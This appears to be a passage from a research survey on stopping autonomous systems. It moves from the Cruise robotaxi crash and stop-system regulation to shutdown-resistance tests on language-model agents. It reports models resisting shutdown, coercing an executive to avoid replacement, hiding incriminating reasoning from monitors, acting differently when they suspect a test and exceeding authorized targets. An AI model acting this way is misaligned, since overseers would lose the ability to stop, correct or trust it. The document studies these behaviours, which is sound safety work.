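Koopman finds no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services, although the remote staff had seen and heard the collision. A bystander called them instead. Cruise's incident team initially classified the crash as minor, and word of the dragging didn't clearly reach the company's crisis team until more than six hours later.

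Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and might have braked before the first impact. A person in the car can act without waiting for a remote connection and can feel a bump that a remote operator might miss. Safety drivers can still be distracted, so this supports keeping them for longer but doesn't show that they would always react in time.

### Stop systems outside the planner

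If a remote operator can't be relied on, the car needs a way to stop without one. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car and the automated system is outside its design conditions, so neither can be relied on to stop the car properly.

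Brettin and colleagues propose a system whose only function is to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car may drive, with or without a remote operator, only where this system can bring it to an adequate stop. Safety then depends on this onboard system instead of a radio link, whose reliability is almost impossible to guarantee.

Because the stop system is separate from the learned planner, it can still override the planner if the planner has learned the wrong objective or values continuing to drive too highly. Engineers can also test the stop system on its own. This design is close to the small, verified module that Carey recommended for agents with faulty objectives.

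The separation works only to the extent that the two systems are independent. If both use the same cameras, power supply or brakes, one fault can disable both. Kröger and Brettin point to the nuclear industry, where adding copies of a component hasn't been enough to achieve extremely low failure rates, and engineers also need components of different designs. In the Cruise crash, the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A separate stop system relying on the same sensors would have had the same blind spot.

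A simpler check can sometimes detect a problem that the main system misses. The Cruise car came to its final stop because its software detected a slipping wheel, although it never recognized that a person was trapped. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A rule that keeps the car stopped after a collision until a person lets it move would have been simpler still, but it would have depended on detecting the collision and on someone being available to respond.

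Some designs for protecting an off switch are dangerous on the road. Holtman suggested that an agent should run only while it receives signed permission messages, and shut down when they stop. In a car, every gap in mobile coverage would count as an order to stop, and the simulations in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* show what could happen if the car responded by braking sharply. The car would have to respond with a manoeuvre suited to the road, so the off switch would again depend on perception and planning.

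Separating the stop system from the planner doesn't remove the planner's incentives either. As with human takeovers, if the planner loses reward in training whenever the stop system cuts a journey short, it may learn to avoid whatever triggers a stop.

### Rules on remote stopping and emergencies

California approved new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that concern emergencies:

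- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- First responders must have access to a manual override.
- Local officials can close an area to automated vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it.
- Companies must report cases in which a vehicle becomes immobilized.

The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Inside Global Tech reports that since that date police have been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and that the company has 72 hours to respond.

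The 30-second limit would help firefighters when a stationary taxi blocks their route. But Cruise's car started to pull over less than two seconds after its crash, and a car that reacts that quickly could finish pulling over long before anyone answered. Emergency workers also don't always want a car to stop. Firefighters may need it to move out of the way, while the responders at the Cruise crash asked remote staff to keep the car still so that they could free the pedestrian.

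The state's rules for commercial deployment cover stopping in more detail. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how its vehicle can come to a complete controlled stop after a failure that would endanger people, including how it would move clear of active lanes "to the extent practicable". For driverless vehicles, the company must also have a backup communications network and explain what happens if the connection fails or a remote worker triggers a minimal risk condition. The preference for clearing the lane applies to system failures. A company that extended it to collisions without an exception for trapped pedestrians could repeat Cruise's mistake.

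European rules are more detailed about when a car may set off again. Kröger and Brettin report that, under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. In Germany and Switzerland, the operator reviews the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The 2024 international standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and requires human involvement every time a vehicle resumes driving.

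Kröger and Brettin find that neither the laws nor the standards explain in detail how to get a stranded car moving again. An operator may have to choose between leaving a car in a dangerous place and moving it when that is also dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest avoiding this choice by allowing automated driving only where the car can stop at an acceptable risk. Automated driving might then not be allowed on a motorway without a hard shoulder, even if the car could drive along it well.

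## Shutdown tests on language-model agents

Stopping a language-model agent while it fixes a bug or solves maths problems usually does less harm than stopping a car in traffic, because it only leaves the work unfinished. Researchers have told such agents to stop partway through a task and counted how often they complied.

### Unfinished maths problems

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

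Clearer instructions greatly reduced shutdown resistance. Telling the models to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, rebuilt the test at Google DeepMind and ran it 1,000 times in each condition on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so a model that first tried to hand in its answers also failed.

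| Condition | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The instructions that gave shutdown precedence also removed the behaviour in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs. Either 500 or 1,000 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model ignores no more than one request in 130, the limit set earlier, but only in situations like these. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found the other team's clarified prompts less effective than their own. They accept that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

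They conclude that the models were acting to finish their assigned task and that it was unclear which instruction took priority. In the running example's terms, a model told only to solve the problems does worse by stopping, and an instruction that ranks shutdown first changes what counts as success. The last row of the table supports this, because Gemini had already finished the task and shutdown could no longer interfere with it.

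A commenter on their post accepts the account of what the models did but still finds the first result worrying, because developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that would help with a task. One of the researchers replies that a goal from the prompt is much easier to limit than one acquired in training, because developers can also use the prompt to specify which constraints take priority.

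In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. Most models tried to coerce an executive even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims. An unfinished task can't easily explain that result. Lynch and colleagues couldn't tell how much of it came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

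### Thorstad's reading

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He denies that the maths experiment gives much reason to expect resistance when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, and he gives four reasons:

- Nothing in the task would cause significant harm.
- It is a single study of a single task.
- After clarification, most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen.
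- Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the behaviour with still clearer instructions.

The first reason is a good one for an agent that gives weight to human wishes, because nothing in a maths quiz suggests danger. The last is less reassuring in practice, because an operator who needs to stop a faulty agent may not have written the right instruction beforehand.

Thorstad also counts the replacement condition as evidence that giving models a reason for shutdown removes resistance. But Gemini already complied every time before the researchers added the information about replacement, so the experiment can't show whether the reason helped. They added it to see whether a greater threat would make Gemini resist again.

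### Stop requests in recorded work

*ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, addresses the complaint about a single task. Its method turns a record of an agent's work into a shutdown test:

1. Take a recorded conversation in which an agent works on a task.
2. Cut it at a chosen point.
3. Insert a request to stop.
4. Give the result to the model under test and record its reply.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for proof that the request is genuine. A reply counts as non-compliant if it postpones, refuses or proposes more work. The test program blocks the proposed work, so the results show what the model would try to do next.

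The researchers drew 50 tasks from each of three datasets. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains difficult command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They gave seven models six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 evaluations. Overall, the models did not comply in 0.8% of evaluations on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

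| Model | Non-compliant, SWE-bench | Non-compliant, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliant, SWE-chat | Stopped, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
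| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 93.9% |

The last column is lower than you would expect from the non-compliance rates because some replies neither stopped nor continued the work. Many were empty or in the wrong format. Fable 5 was never non-compliant on Terminal-Bench, but it didn't register a stop in 6.1% of cases. Such a reply does no further damage by itself, but an operator who needs the agent to stop can't rely on it.

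The datasets use different reply formats and scoring rules, so the kind of work may not explain all the variation between them. A separate test gave 19 models only the plainest request to stop, with no way to verify it, on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Fifteen models failed to stop in at most 10% of cases, but Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed in 44% and the small Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%. Three other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, stopped every time. With only 50 replies per model, a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%.

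### Which requests agents ignored

The six requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text). The budget warning produced the most non-compliance on SWE-bench, the scheduled shutdown on Terminal-Bench and the plain order on SWE-chat. Rates for individual models were sometimes much higher than the averages across models. Qwen, for example, failed to comply with 27% of production-incident requests on Terminal-Bench and 18% of plain orders on SWE-chat.

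The cancelled-task request produced the least non-compliance in all three datasets. The agent learns from that request that nobody will use its changes, so continuing has no value and the off-switch calculation would predict less resistance. The requests also differ in other ways, so the result only weakly supports this explanation.

Non-compliance also varied with the timing of the request. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% near the beginning of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, as more agents replied that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 22% to 3%, mainly because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

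### Genuine and forged requests

An agent has some reason to distrust a stop request, because attackers can plant instructions in the files, web pages and database results it reads. In the main experiment, the operator therefore signs each stop request with a secret key. The agent is given the operator's key fingerprint in advance and can ask the test program to check the signature, but it may also stop without checking.

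*ShutdownMod* ran the same requests as plain text before adding this protocol. It also planted the overseer's emergency halt in data that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, where stopping would be a mistake. It counts replies without a decision as non-compliant only in the runs without verification, so the non-compliance rates with and without verification aren't directly comparable. The table instead shows how often each model failed to register a stop on Terminal-Bench.

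| Model | Didn't stop on genuine requests, with verification | Didn't stop on genuine requests, without verification | Stopped on planted requests, without verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
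| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Six models stopped more reliably with verification. DeepSeek did much worse, mostly because a fifth of its replies registered no decision. The more complicated reply format may have caused this.

Without verification, the models that best obeyed genuine requests were generally the easiest to stop with a planted one. But this trade-off is less strict than it appears in the table, because the planted requests used only one of the six wordings. Kimi and DeepSeek stopped every time they received that wording as a genuine request, but each stopped on only 5 of the 32 planted copies. They must have used something other than the wording to tell the two apart, such as where the message appeared.

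How sure an agent should be that a shutdown request is genuine before obeying it depends on the harm that ignoring it could cause. As our own example, suppose that continuing is worth 10 if the request is forged and −30 if it is genuine, while stopping is worth 0. Stopping is then better whenever the agent gives the request more than a 25% chance of being genuine. If −30 is replaced with −3,000, the threshold falls to about 0.33%. In the second case, an agent that demanded proof before every stop would be far too cautious about forgery, but an attacker could interrupt an agent that stopped so readily whenever they wanted.

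Agents sometimes failed to comply even after the program had confirmed the signature. These cases made up 61% of non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-chat figure is high partly because agents confirmed nearly three quarters of all requests there. The published percentages imply that agents on SWE-chat failed to comply with about 1.1% of confirmed requests and 2.0% of the others. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were about 0.9% and 6%. The agents chose whether to check, so those that did may already have been more willing to stop.

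Every check that ran on the two benchmarks confirmed the request. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether agents keep working when a signature turns out to be false, which verification is also meant to ensure.

### Stated reasons and motives

A separate model classified the explanations in the non-compliant replies. On SWE-bench, 52% of these replies gave no reason for continuing. The most common explanation on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious (39%), and on SWE-chat it was that the task came first (26%). Kimi treated one budget warning, which ordered it to stop, as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

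Some of these replies reflect confusion about the options. In 18.5% of the classified SWE-chat cases, the agent agreed to stop and asked for no extra time, but failed the test because it chose the action for postponing. The share was 46% among plain orders to stop.

An agent's explanation can also be wrong or incomplete. Most of the suspicious replies on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, and few of them included a signature check. An agent whose only objection was doubt about the sender could easily have settled it by running the check, though an agent that suspected an attack might also have distrusted the offer of a check. In about 5% of the classified SWE-chat cases, the agent blamed a failed signature check. The classifier recorded this explanation even if the check had succeeded or had never been run.

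Written reasoning may become less informative as models become more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes mainly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

To learn about an agent's motives, researchers have to change the situation and see whether its behaviour changes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this by moving the shutdown to the end of the task. This method still can't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same choice in every condition.

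### Recognizing a test

Models may behave differently if they suspect a test. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of tests and always shuts down in those, but refuses 10% of requests it takes to be real. Its measured refusal rate would be 0.5%, a twentieth of its rate in use.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that in 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, its output included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% for runs in which it failed to comply despite an advance instruction to allow shutdown. Gemini may have resisted because it treated getting past the message as the real puzzle.

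*ShutdownMod* uses recorded work partly to make its tests harder to recognize. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the shutdown request and the agent's reply included, transcripts averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Real deployment transcripts in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as ordinary use. However, the same SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 without the request and reply, so adding them made the sessions look much more like tests. The tested agents may have noticed more or less than the judges did.

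Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models do. Sonnet 5 still failed on the plainest request 44% of the time. There is some direct evidence that recognising an evaluation affects behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's awareness of evaluation modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

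### What the results say about the theorems

*ShutdownMod* doesn't report that any of its seven models was built with one of the formal constructions. OpenAI's general account of how it trains reasoning models describes reinforcement learning that refines their reasoning and helps them follow its policies. It doesn't mention a compensating term or a reward for neutrality about run length. Cullen and colleagues trained four smaller models with DReST, but these tests don't include them. The results therefore measure what ordinary training produces, and the refusal rate can neither confirm nor refute a theorem about utility indifference.

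The tests can still check some of the assumptions behind the theorems. They show that obedience in one setting is a poor guide to obedience in another, since Qwen's non-compliance rate was thirteen times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. These models don't meet the conditions of a guarantee that assumes obedience to every possible request. The low refusal rates are evidence against the claim that ordinary training makes every capable model resist shutdown. But they don't refute Krakovna and Kramar's counting argument, which concerns states unlike those in training, because these models have probably seen many instructions to stop during training.

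The main experiment also tests only the first of Soares and colleagues' five requirements, that the agent stop when someone asks. The agents could not prevent a request, provoke one or build a successor. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. But Hudson's monitor test did give models a chance to prevent shutdown, and with the ordinary prompt they usually took it.

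An agent that obeys a stop order may still exceed other limits. GPT-5.6 Sol was non-compliant in at most 0.3% of cases on each dataset, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when it faced difficult or impossible tasks without production safeguards. Astra never did so in the same evaluation, though OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

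To test one of the constructions, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it, then interrupt both versions while they work on a task. The DReST experiments compare models trained with and without the construction, but their prompts ask a model to choose between described options. The interruption test would also have to give the agent a real opportunity to influence whether the shutdown request arrives, because an indifferent agent and a merely obedient one should behave differently when they have that opportunity.
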